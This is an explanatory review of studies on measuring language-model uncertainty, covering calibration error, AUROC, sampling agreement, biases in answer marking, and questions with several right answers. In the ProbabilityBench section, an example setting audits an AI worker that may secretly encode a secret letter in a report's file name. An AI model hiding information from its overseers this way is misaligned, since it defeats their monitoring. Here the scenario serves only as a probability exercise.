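A model with an RMS calibration error of 80 on HLE can have any AUROC from useless to perfect, because calibration and discrimination are separate properties. Suppose a model gets 10% of an exam right and states 99% confidence on its right answers and 89% on its wrong ones. Its error is 84, while an equally accurate model that states 90% on every answer has an error of 80. Yet a user who kept only the first model's answers above 95% would get every right answer and no wrong ones.

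*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) raises a related objection to Phan and colleagues' use of high errors on this measure as a sign of hallucination. A model that always answers wrongly and states 0% confidence has an error of zero, while one that always answers correctly and states 0% confidence has an error of 100. The paper adds that some users ignore low-confidence warnings, so withholding low-confidence answers may be better than showing them with the confidence stated.

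HLE's leaderboard reports accuracy and calibration error but not AUROC. Its figures support the claim that models are overconfident on expert questions, but they don't show whether the same model's less confident answers are more often wrong.

### Ninety-four ultrasound cases, twenty answers each

*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, June 2026) tested that claim directly and compared stated confidence with sampling consistency. The study used 94 multiple-choice cases from the website of the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine. Each case had one to five images, a brief note on the patient and five possible diagnoses. Four vision-language models answered every case 20 times, stating their confidence each time. By majority vote, GPT-4o got 47% right, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 55%, GPT-5 68% and Gemini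 3 Pro 72%. On the median case, 59% of the site's users, mostly radiologists and trainees, had chosen the right diagnosis.

The table compares three scores. "Stated" is the confidence the model states in its first answer, and "agreement" is the share of the 20 runs that gave the most common answer. "Combined" multiplies each option's share of the runs by the average confidence stated for it, and takes the highest result. If 12 of 20 runs choose an option with 80% confidence on average, that option's score is 0.6 × 80%, or 48%.

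| Model and score | AUROC | Spearman correlation | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, stated | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, agreement | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, combined | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5, stated | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5, agreement | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5, combined | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
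| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, stated | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, agreement | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, combined | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o, stated | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o, agreement | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o, combined | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

Han and colleagues conclude that agreement is generally a better signal than stated confidence. This is clear for Gemini 3 Pro, where the 95% interval for AUROC is 0.44 to 0.63 for stated confidence and 0.68 to 0.90 for agreement. For each of the other three models, the two AUROCs are within 0.04 of each other, and for two of these models stated confidence has the slightly higher one. With 94 cases, most of these AUROCs are uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction.

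When the researchers averaged the stated confidence of all the runs that chose the majority answer, instead of using only the first answer's confidence, AUROC fell from 0.71 to 0.64 for Claude and from 0.72 to 0.66 for GPT-5, but rose from 0.53 to 0.66 for Gemini. They suspect that chance variation between runs produced the good first-answer results.

The researchers prefer the combined score, the only one that correlated significantly with accuracy in all four models. But its AUROC is only 0.01 to 0.05 higher than that of agreement, and they devised it after seeing the data, so they ask for a test on other cases. Its advantage in ECE is larger, but partly because the score is a product of two factors that are at most 1. The product can't be higher than either factor, and lowering all of an overconfident model's scores brings them closer to its accuracy.

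The study's labels make some results sound worse than they are. It classes any correlation up to 0.39 as weak, including the 0.36 for GPT-5's stated confidence. Yet that confidence has an AUROC of 0.72, so it could help a clinic decide which cases to review first.

Like any sampling method, checking agreement between runs misses errors that a model repeats, and these models mostly gave the same answer from run to run. The method is also slow. GPT-5 took 71 seconds on average to answer a case once and about half an hour to answer it 20 times. Around ten runs were enough for stable results, but they still took GPT-5 about a quarter of an hour per case.

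### Why the numbers are high

Models also tend to state high confidence about images. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro asked two early models, GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision, about 39 photographs taken in Japan, and both were overconfident. GPT-4V counted one octopus in a photograph of five and Gemini counted two, each with 100% confidence. But GPT-4V stated 0% confidence for a flock of birds too large to count. In the same study, GPT-4 was underconfident when judging whether sentences were positive or negative, with 92% accuracy but only 79% average confidence.

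One plausible cause is the way developers and benchmarks grade models. As *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out, most evaluations count right answers and give no credit for "I don't know". Under such a rule a model loses nothing by stating 95% every time. A Brier score would penalise it. If a model has a probability p of being right and states confidence c, its expected score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

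which is lowest, and so best, when c equals p. On a question it has a 10% chance of getting right, stating 95% gives an expected score of 0.81 and stating 10% gives 0.09. Training against such a score would therefore reward honest numbers. Post-training may add to the problem, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that it made stated confidence less well calibrated.

Defenders of stated confidence argue that much of the trouble comes from how researchers ask for it and interpret it. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, tested this with phrases instead of numbers. Their prompt gave the model a list of uncertainty phrases and five worked examples. They then scored the confidence of its answers using a table of 115 phrases, with values taken from psychology studies that averaged 336 human ratings per phrase. "Toss-up", for example, counts as 50%. With GPT-4o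 on the science exam SciQ, this score had an AUROC 5.6 points higher than semantic entropy and needed only one answer per question. But on GSM8K's maths problems, the same model's phrases did worse than chance.

Duan and colleagues attribute the mixed results to models using confidence phrases differently from humans. Models often write "possible" about answers they are much surer of than a human using the word would be. Duan and colleagues' method, VOCAL, therefore learns a value for each phrase from answers marked right or wrong. Unlike temperature scaling, VOCAL can improve the ranking of answers as well as the calibration, because it can place "possible" above "likely" if a model is right more often when it writes "possible". They report that VOCAL clearly beats other methods that use a single answer and roughly matches those that need several.

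The method still depends on the model varying its words. If a model writes "very likely" every time, no choice of values can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. In the paper's tests on GSM8K, small models such as Llama 3.2 3B used a much narrower range of phrases than GPT-4o.

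## Long and free-form answers: how the scoring changes the correlation

Multiple-choice answers can be marked without judgement, but when a model answers in its own words, a person, a formula or another model must mark the answer, and some of those marks will be wrong. AUROC and correlation coefficients then compare the uncertainty estimate with these marks rather than with the answers' actual correctness.

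Suppose the question is where Antarctica had its record low temperature, and the reference answer is "Vostok station". ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap, gives the correct sentence "Scientists measured the record at Vostok station in 1983" a score of 0.36, because seven of its nine words are not in the reference. The wrong answer "McMurdo station" scores higher, at 0.50.

Researchers can avoid this problem by scoring only a short final answer after long reasoning, or by setting tasks whose entire answer a program can compute. Benchmarks of both types appeared in 2026.

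### Long reasoning with a short final answer

In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) collected 685,000 responses from twelve open models. The questions cover school arithmetic (SVAMP and GSM8K), school science (ARC and SciQ), MMLU, university-level calculations (SciBench) and graduate-level science (GPQA). Responses averaged 286 tokens on SVAMP and 2,403 on GPQA.

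The final answers are short. For calculations, a follow-up prompt extracts the number. For multiple-choice questions, the model writes out its reasoning about each option in a separate run and concludes that the option is right or wrong. "Long-form" therefore describes the reasoning more than the answer, and the results are a poor guide to essays or reports that make many claims.

The researchers took 250 questions from each dataset, ran every prompt ten times, and applied four methods to the same stored responses. The first two were stated confidence and P(True), the model's check of its own answer. The third, claim-conditioned probability, scores each token by whether its most likely alternatives would change the meaning, then multiplies the token scores. The fourth, answer frequency, is a form of sampling consistency that measures the share of the ten runs that reached the same final answer.

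Only answer frequency was well calibrated. Stated confidence clustered on a few high values, and in instruction-tuned models it had no apparent relation to correctness. It tracked correctness somewhat better in reasoning models, most clearly in OpenAI's gpt-oss models on GPQA and SciBench. In several models, P(True) was close to 1 for almost every answer. Claim-conditioned probability failed because it multiplies many numbers below one. If every token scored 0.999, a 286-token response would score 0.75 and a 2,403-token response would score 0.09, whether or not the answers were right.

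However, the benchmark's scoring of multiple-choice responses favours answer frequency. Each response ends in a yes-or-no verdict on one option, and the benchmark scores all ten responses, including those in the minority. If seven responses say yes and three say no, the seven get a confidence of 70% and the three get 30%. One of the two verdicts must be right, so the lower half of the calibration plot mirrors the upper half. Accuracy at 30% confidence is always 100% minus accuracy at 70%, and responses at 50% are right exactly half the time.

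This matters because Müller and colleagues summarise each plot by the Pearson correlation between confidence and accuracy across its bins, weighting every bin equally. If the size of a majority had no bearing on whether it was right, and majorities were right 60% of the time whether the vote was six to four or unanimous, the correlation would still be 0.90. But the mirroring does not guarantee that confidence matches accuracy, so the good calibration the researchers report is better evidence for answer frequency than the correlations are.

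In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) found the same ranking of methods for short free-text answers. They asked a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model 1,500 SimpleQA questions, sampled 16 answers to each, and had a language model group the answers by meaning.

| Signal | AUROC | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between answers | 0.83 | 0.25 |
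| P(True) | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.78 |

They too scored all the sampled answers. That makes ranking easier than scoring only the most common answer, since an answer that appears once in 16 runs is usually wrong. This may help explain why agreement did so much better here than in the survey by Xia and colleagues, where it performed poorly on SimpleQA.

Matta and colleagues also checked whether the scores behave like probabilities. A model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers should add up to 1, but for stated confidence the total was off by 5.1 on average, with the model nearly certain of several incompatible answers to the same question.

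Agreement had a different fault, sometimes falling when a question became easier. When the researchers gave the model the answer to the first step of a two-step question, agreement was lower than on the full question in 31% of cases, even though the remaining step is logically easier. With 16 runs, agreement moves in steps of about 0.06, so some of these drops could be chance. Agreement also shifted by 0.16 on average when the researchers paraphrased a question.

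### Probabilities near 100% and a misleading ECE

In a separate experiment, Müller and colleagues measured the probabilities that base and tuned models gave to the option letters on 25,316 multiple-choice questions. Most instruction-tuned models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all their probability on one letter, whatever the question. Among reasoning models, gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral also concentrated their probability on one letter, while Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-R1 models spread theirs more widely and were about as well calibrated as base models, or better. The researchers suspect that differences in training explain this, but they could not test it because the developers have not published the details.

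Some of the contrast between base and instruction-tuned models may come from how well each type followed the prompt. With the prompt behind the main results, base models gave the four answer letters only 24% of their probability on average, compared with 99% for instruction-tuned models. The researchers rescaled the four probabilities to add up to 1. A plainer prompt raised the base models' share to 59%.

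A model whose confidence hardly varies can still have a low expected calibration error (ECE) if it is usually right. Müller and colleagues show this with two plots from their results. In the first, accuracy rises clearly with confidence. The second has a lower ECE, even though they see no meaningful relation between confidence and accuracy in it.

The AUROC in the second case was only slightly lower than in the first, so the scores ranked answers almost as well. A calibration plot can hide this ranking. If a model gives 0.999 to its right answers and 0.95 to its wrong ones, a plot with ten equal bins puts them all in the top bin, but the AUROC is 1. Müller and colleagues say that extreme probabilities make the score useless for individual answers, and that rescaling cannot help because the remaining differences are mostly noise. Their plots don't establish this. An AUROC near 0.5 would, but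 they chose not to use AUROC as a criterion.

### Answers that a program can mark

In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) built SALT, a benchmark whose long answers can be checked in full. It has six main tasks with 1,748 problems. For most tasks, a program generates the problem and computes the one correct answer. For the coding task, the researchers get the correct answer by running a known Python function on new inputs.

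| Task | What the model must write | Units to mark |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | The product of two matrices | 863 |
| Kronecker product | Every entry of one matrix times every entry of another | 8,618 |
| DNA translation | The complement of a DNA sequence | 28,972 |
| First-order logic | Every variable whose truth value follows from given formulas | 8,410 |
| Code | The output of a Python function | 1,934 |
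| Word collection | All words of one type in a text, such as colours, in order | 6,000 |

The model puts its final answer between fixed markers. A script extracts the answer, splits it into units such as matrix entries or words, and compares each unit with the one at the same position in the correct answer. Only an exact match counts, so −135 is wrong if the entry should be 135.

This removes the judge's errors but makes the marks sensitive to position. If the correct list is "red blue green black" and the model leaves out "red", its other three words all count as wrong. Amit and colleagues tried an alternative that allows for skipped units, and precision (the share of the model's units that are right) rose, especially on the logic task. They kept the strict rule because a correct number in the wrong cell of a matrix is still an error. But the strict rule has a drawback for judging uncertainty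 estimates, because a model can be justifiably confident that "blue" appears in the text and SALT will still record a confident mistake.

The researchers compared token-probability scores with stated confidence and P(True) on more than 50 models, but did not test sampling methods. Token-probability scores were significantly better at both calibration and ranking, whereas on MMLU-Pro stated confidence ranked answers better than token probabilities did. One likely reason is that SALT computes the token-probability score from the answer itself, while Tao and colleagues averaged it over a whole explanation.

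For ranking, the best score was the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, with no correction for length. A matrix entry is wrong if any of its digits is wrong, so averaging would dilute the effect of a doubtful digit. Longer numbers also offer more chances for error, so length itself helps predict mistakes. SALT does not penalize a unit for being long, so the sum's advantage is not an artifact of the grading.

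Even so, the scores were bad at finding individual errors within an answer. For many models, AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.7 when comparing only units from the same answer. It was clearly higher for whole lines, such as matrix rows, pooled across all answers. Pooling raises AUROC because a score can then do well by separating easy problems from hard ones. Such a score would help someone decide which of a hundred matrices to recheck, but would be little help in finding the wrong entry in one matrix.

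Errors also cluster. When 15% of the preceding units were wrong, the next was right only about half the time. To test whether earlier errors cause later ones, the researchers edited the models' output partway through the DNA task and had them continue. Introducing errors hurt two to seven times as much as correcting them helped. An uncertainty estimate would therefore be most useful if it caught the first mistake. The clustering also means that the 54,797 units provide much less evidence than the same number of independent units would.

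Across models, Amit and colleagues found no clear relation between precision and AUROC, unlike the strong trend in Tao and colleagues' results for stated numbers. Precision and ECE had a close, V-shaped relation. Among the 34 models with precision below 60%, the rank correlation was −0.90 after accounting for model size, so more accurate models had lower ECE. Among the 16 models above 60%, it was +0.84. This pattern would arise if every model's average confidence were about 60% regardless of its accuracy, because ECE would then mostly measure the distance between the model's accuracy and 60%.

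Reasoning raised precision and lowered ECE but made AUROC worse. The relative loss in AUROC is 23.3% in the main text but a median of about 5% for reasoning models in an appendix, so the direction is clearer than the size. But Tao and colleagues found that reasoning improved AUROC in Qwen3. The difference may again come from which tokens the score covers. Once a model has worked out a result, writing the final answer is mostly copying, and the copied tokens will have high probabilities even if the result is wrong.

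It is unclear how far these findings extend to ordinary questions. The AUROC ranking of the token-probability scores on SALT's lines had a correlation of 0.68 with their ranking on AIME, a mathematics competition, but agreed weakly with their ranking on MMLU-Pro.

### When the marks and the uncertainty score share a bias

Most studies of free-text answers still rely on imperfect marks. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, proved that the damage depends on whether the marking errors are related to the uncertainty score. The argument for unrelated errors goes as follows:

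1. AUROC compares a right answer with a wrong one. In practice, researchers compare an answer *marked* right with an answer *marked* wrong.
2. Let p be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and n the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. A pair is then what it seems with probability pn. It is the wrong way round with probability (1 − p)(1 − n). Otherwise both answers are right or both are wrong.
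3. If the errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score, the score orders genuine pairs as expected at a rate equal to its true AUROC, A. For reversed pairs the rate is 1 − A, and for pairs of the same type it is 0.5.
4. Adding these up and simplifying gives

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5) × (p + n − 1)

If 10% of the marks in each group are wrong, the last factor is 0.8. A true AUROC of 0.80 is then measured as 0.74, and a true AUROC of 1 as 0.90. Amit and colleagues derive the same loss for random errors. Since the factor is the same for every uncertainty estimate, a better estimate still scores higher, given enough data.

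Step 3 fails when something about the answer affects both the mark and the uncertainty score. Length is the obvious candidate, because multiplying token probabilities makes long answers look uncertain and word-overlap measures make them look wrong.

In an invented example, 50 of 100 short answers and 50 of 100 long answers are correct. The marking rule's only mistake is to mark 40 of the 50 correct long answers as wrong.

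| Uncertainty score | True AUROC | AUROC from the marks |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone, longer = more uncertain | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| A useful score unrelated to length | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Length alone, shorter = more uncertain | 0.50 | 0.26 |

The first score knows nothing about correctness, yet it beats the useful one. The third is equally uninformative but looks actively misleading.

### Seven ways of marking the same answers

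Santilli and colleagues tested for this bias with eight uncertainty methods, four models of about 7 billion parameters each, and four question sets. They asked the models to answer in one brief but complete sentence, and varied only the scoring method. Four people also rated each of 450 answers from one model.

Of the seven correctness measures, ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L and SQuAD F1 count shared words. BERTScore and SentenceBERT compare embeddings. AlignScore is a small model trained to check whether two texts are consistent, and the last measure is a prompt to a general language model, Qwen2.5-72B. The cut-off in the table is the score above which an answer counts as correct. Agreement is measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The ranges cover the four raters.

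| Correctness measure | Cut-off | Agreement with people | Correlation with answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.1 | 0.45–0.47 | −0.7 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.1 | 0.45–0.47 | −0.7 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.3 | 0.20–0.21 | −0.6 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| SQuAD F1 | 0.3 | 0.17–0.21 | −0.6 |
| BERTScore | 0.8 | 0.13–0.16 | −0.7 |
| SentenceBERT | 0.4 | 0.47–0.50 | −0.5 |
| SentenceBERT | 0.9 | 0 | −0.4 |
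| ROUGE-L, recall only | 1.0 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.0 |
| AlignScore | 0.5 | 0.82–0.87 | −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B as judge | none | 0.80–0.85 | 0.0 |

The raters agreed with one another at 0.83 to 0.86, and AlignScore and the Qwen judge agreed with them about as well. ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.5, which several well-known studies used, agreed with people no better than chance. Full-sentence answers contain too many words that are not in the short reference to reach the cut-off. The recall version of ROUGE-L ignores extra words and agreed with people much better, but a model could score well on it by listing several candidate answers.

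Several uncertainty scores depend on answer length too. The raw probability of the answer had a rank correlation of −0.9 with length. Perplexity, which corrects for length, had a weaker correlation in the opposite direction (+0.3). A probe trained on ROUGE-L scores picked up their length bias (−0.7), but a probe trained on the Qwen judge's scores showed no correlation with length (0.0).

The combined effect matched the theory. Answer length alone was competitive with real uncertainty methods under the word-overlap and embedding measures, but came last under AlignScore and the Qwen judge. The relative ranking of raw answer probability, perplexity and the probes also depended on the correctness measure, and Santilli and colleagues suggest that this explains why raw answer probability ranked high in an earlier benchmark.

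Judge models can introduce their own biases. If the same model marks the answers and helps compute the uncertainty score, its mistakes may affect both. Santilli and colleagues also suggest that writing style could influence both a judge's marks and a model's stated confidence. They tested judges only on questions with a single short answer, and they recommend comparing a judge with human raters before using it on a new task.

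### Published correlations can be too high or too low

Random marking errors weaken a correlation. If half the answers are right, and 10% of both the right and the wrong answers are marked incorrectly, a true correlation of 0.51 between uncertainty and error shrinks to about 0.41. A weak published correlation for free text may therefore partly reflect poor marking. That explanation doesn't apply to the low AUROCs within single answers on SALT, although SALT's strict rule about position may have lowered them.

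Shared biases can raise or lower the result, depending on the uncertainty score. Huang and colleagues used sentence embeddings on both sides of their comparison, which could have inflated the correlations for resampling but not those for token scores. In the survey by Abbasli and colleagues, GPT-4's AUROC dropped when it wrote out its reasoning. If its answers varied in length, bias as well as noise could explain part of that drop.

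Better marking should raise the figures for estimates that track errors and lower them for those that merely track length. An easy check is to report the AUROC of answer length alone, as Santilli and colleagues did. A high value could mean that long answers really are worse, as with SALT's longer numbers, or that the marking penalises length. A few hundred human ratings are usually enough to tell which. The same check is useful for questions about images, where answer length and refusals can also affect the scores.

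## Questions with more than one right answer

A model's answers can vary from run to run because the model lacks the knowledge to settle on one answer, or because the question has several right answers. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic, and better training could reduce it. They call the second kind aleatoric, and it would remain even in a perfect model. Only epistemic uncertainty is a reason to expect a mistake, but most uncertainty estimates respond to both.

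Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, illustrate the difference with two questions about diabetes. One asks which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack, and the only right answer is insulin. The other asks which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, and several drugs are plausible. Suppose a model answers each question 30 times, with these invented results:

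| Question | Replies | Semantic entropy | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing hormone, type 1 | Insulin 10, glucagon 10, cortisol 10 | 1.10 | 10 of 30 |
| Medication, type 2 | Metformin 10, sulfonylureas 10, DPP-4 inhibitors 10 | 1.10 | 30 of 30 |

The entropy is identical, but the model is guessing in one case and right every time in the other.

Many such questions can lower an estimate's AUROC considerably, though a few make little difference. Suppose a model answers 100 single-answer questions. It gets 70 right with zero entropy. On the other 30 it guesses among three options, with an entropy of 1.10, and gets 10 right. Entropy then has an AUROC of 0.94. If we add 100 questions like the one about medication, all answered correctly with an entropy of 1.10, the AUROC drops to 0.69, although the model and its answers to the first 100 questions have not changed.

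### Building questions with a known spread of answers

To test estimates on such questions, Tomov and colleagues needed to know how often a perfect model would give each answer. They took questions from two collections, MAQA and AmbigQA, and searched the English Wikipedia for passages containing a question's keywords and one of its accepted answers. A separate model checked that each passage stated the fact. They then took each answer's share of the passages as its true probability. For a question asking for one princess in the film *Frozen*, they found 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives probabilities of 67% and 33%. The resulting sets, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, have 468 and 2,553 questions.

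They then split a model's total uncertainty into two parts:

total = H(p\*) + KL(p\* ‖ p)

Here p\* is the true distribution and p is the model's. The entropy of the true distribution, H(p\*), measures ambiguity. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence Σ p\* log(p\* ÷ p), measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one, and is zero when they match. A good estimate of missing knowledge should rank questions by this divergence.

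The researchers tested seven estimates on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B, each before and after instruction tuning. Four use the model's outputs: semantic entropy, the probability of the most likely answer, a similarity-weighted score called SAR, and iterative prompting, which checks whether a wrong answer placed in the prompt changes the reply. Two are probes trained on internal activations, and the last measures disagreement among the three models. Each score below is the chance that an estimate puts two questions in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. TriviaQA is the single-answer comparison.

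| Estimate | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Most likely answer's probability | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| SAR | 0.73–0.86 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Two-layer probe | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
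| Disagreement among models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Tomov and colleagues describe performance under ambiguity as close to random, which fits most of the MAQA\* results but is too strong for AmbigQA\*. When they tested only whether a model's distance was above or below a cut-off, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.75 on AmbigQA\* with the untuned Gemma model. They attribute this to the many questions in that set that have almost a single answer. The probes' scores also fell less than those of the other methods, partly because they started lower. On the untuned Qwen model, the linear probe scored 0.65 on both TriviaQA and MAQA\*.

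The problem was worse in larger models. From the 1-billion- to the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA\*. The spread in the small model's answers mostly reflected missing knowledge, because it often had none of the right answers. As the model's knowledge grew with size, more of the spread came from the questions having several right answers.

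### Why the spread of answers cannot identify its cause

Tomov and colleagues also explain this theoretically. When a question has one right answer, the model's distance from the truth is the negative log of the probability it gives that answer, so high entropy guarantees a large distance. For example, if no answer has more than 40% of the probability, the right answer has at most 40%, and the distance is at least −ln 0.4, or about 0.92.

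Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee because a model can be confidently wrong, though not often if it performs well on average. Suppose half of a model's predictions put at least 95% probability on one answer, and its average distance over all questions is 0.3. Each confident mistake has a distance of at least −ln 0.05, or 3.0, so they can make up at most 10% of all predictions, or 20% of the confident ones.

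Neither argument works once several answers can be right. For any distribution p that a model produces over K answers, the truth could be exactly p, making the distance zero, or the only right answer could be the one with the lowest probability under p, making the distance at least log K. Any score computed from p alone has the same value in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

Combining several models doesn't remove the difficulty. Their disagreement is usually measured by mutual information, which is the entropy of their averaged prediction minus the average of their individual entropies. If three models each spread their answers evenly over the three diabetes drugs, mutual information is zero, as it should be. If each model always names the same drug, but a different one from the other two models, mutual information reaches its maximum of 1.10, even though the averaged prediction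 is still an even spread.

The proof shows that the two causes can't be separated in general, but not how often they are confused in practice. It also doesn't cover probes, for which the evidence is purely experimental.

### Distance from the true distribution is not error

MAQA\* and AmbigQA\* test whether uncertainty estimates track a model's distance from the true distribution of answers, which doesn't directly show whether uncertain answers are more often wrong. For example, one MAQA\* question asks for an essential component of the fire triangle, and Wikipedia counts put the true distribution at 35% heat, 36% fuel and 29% oxygen. A model that answers "oxygen" every time has zero entropy and is always right, but its distance from that distribution is about 2.2 because it never mentions the other two. The low entropy is correct for a user who wants to know which answers to check, although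 by the researchers' measure it has failed to detect a large gap in knowledge.

The instruction-tuned models gave the same answer nearly every time on most questions, even ambiguous ones, which increased their average distance.

Treating Wikipedia frequencies as the truth is also debatable. The researchers argue that an ideal model would reproduce the frequencies in its training data, and they obtained similar results with two other text collections. But they acknowledge that nobody has shown language models approach these frequencies as training data grows. How often Wikipedia mentions a diabetes drug is a poor guide to how often a doctor should prescribe it.

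### Three versions of the same question

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested correctness directly. They used GPT-5 to rewrite 539 MAQA questions in three forms, which people then checked and edited. The first form has a single correct answer. The second accepts any of several answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out a necessary detail, as in "When was that building constructed?", so the only acceptable response is to ask for it.

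The comparison covers 16 uncertainty estimates on five models, the newest being GPT-4.1, and includes no reasoning models. It uses the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as the most uncertain ones are discarded, as a fraction of the improvement from discarding the worst answers first. Random discarding scores 0 and a perfect ordering scores 1.

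Averaged over the five models, all 16 estimates did worse on questions with several right answers than on questions with one. Their PRRs ranged from 0.45 to 0.64 on single-answer questions and from 0.26 to 0.43 on the others. Results varied widely between models, though. Each cell below gives the single-answer result first, then the result for questions with several answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Semantic entropy | Answer probability | Stated confidence |
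|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% → 76% | 0.61 → 0.64 | 0.59 → 0.59 | 0.43 → 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69% → 77% | 0.61 → 0.48 | 0.56 → 0.46 | 0.44 → 0.34 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 65% → 71% | 0.53 → 0.53 | 0.54 → 0.55 | 0.57 → 0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% → 85% | 0.74 → 0.24 | 0.71 → 0.21 | 0.76 → 0.08 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95% → 92% | 0.45 → 0.25 | 0.50 → 0.28 | 0.86 → 0.30 |

For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen, semantic entropy and answer probability were about as useful as they were on single-answer questions, but for Llama 3.3 70B they lost most of their usefulness. This resembles the effect of size in the Gemma family and fits the same explanation, that a model must have learned several right answers before it can split its probability among them. The GPT-4.1 figures are less certain, because that model made only 28 mistakes on the single-answer questions and 44 on those with several right answers.

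Goloburda and colleagues explain that token-probability scores fall because the model splits its probability among the valid answers. If it splits it evenly among N answers, each has probability 1/N and an uncertainty of log N. With four valid answers, a correct reply has an uncertainty of 1.39 even if the model gives wrong answers no probability. This does not explain the drop in stated confidence, since a model could state 95% for each of the four.

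When a question lacked a necessary detail, the models almost always picked an interpretation and answered, typically with lower uncertainty than on ordinary wrong answers. When the researchers mixed these questions with the single-answer ones, PRRs fell to between 0.34 and 0.45. Llama 3.1 8B asked for clarification 3.5% of the time, and the other models less than 1%. However, the prompt told them to reply in one sentence and "provide only the answer", which discourages clarifying questions, so the low rates are weak evidence of how these models handle vague questions in ordinary use.

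### Cases with an exactly known probability

Wikipedia counts only approximate the true probabilities. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the approximation by simulating the cases. A program draws the facts of a case, applies a fixed rule to decide the outcome, and writes a short memo that omits some of the facts. The same memo can therefore go with either outcome, and the program determines the exact probability of each. The three settings are peer review, company defaults, and an audit of an AI worker that may be leaking a secret letter.

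The audit shows how the exact probability is worked out. The worker files a report under a random 16-letter name. Half the time, it secretly replaces the letter at one particular position with the secret letter. The memo narrows the secret letter down to a range of m letters. Suppose the letter at the key position falls in that range:

1. If the worker leaked the secret, each of the m letters was equally likely to appear there, so this letter had a chance of 1/m.
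2. If it didn't, all 26 letters were equally likely, so the chance was 1/26.
3. Leaking and not leaking were equally likely beforehand, so the probability of a leak is (1/m) ÷ (1/m + 1/26), which simplifies to 26 ÷ (26 + m).

With a range of four letters, "yes" is correct in 87% of cases. A model that answers "yes" will be wrong in the other 13% however much it knows, so the best confidence it can state is 87%.

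Dai and colleagues tested 16 recent models, half built to return probabilities directly and half ordinary language models. Each model saw 25 example memos with their outcomes, then gave a probability for new cases. The researchers scored these probabilities by their KL divergence from the exact ones. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest in the peer review setting, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest in the other two.

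More examples didn't always help. In peer review, going from no examples to 50 improved the average divergence of Jev, a model built for such decisions, from 0.248 to 0.203, but worsened that of GPT-5.6 Luna from 0.199 to 0.411. A model that gave every paper the overall acceptance rate of 24% would be perfectly calibrated and score about 0.36, which is better than Luna's score with 50 examples.

The exact probabilities also provide a check on calibration measures. One such measure takes the largest calibration gap across many subgroups. Even the true probabilities had an error above zero on this measure at every sample size tested, purely because of chance in the outcomes. Small errors on such measures in other studies could have the same cause.

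*ProbabilityBench* doesn't test whether a model can tell ignorance from ambiguity. A poor score could mean that the model failed to learn the rule from 25 examples, or that it learned the rule but reported the wrong confidence.

### Do single-answer benchmarks flatter the estimates?

Tomov and colleagues object that researchers have tested nearly all uncertainty estimates on questions with one right answer, where spread across a model's possible answers can only reflect ignorance. The objection applies to most of the evidence from exams and trivia. An AUROC of 0.84 on TriviaQA is weak evidence of how well the same estimate would work on requests for advice, recommendations or examples.

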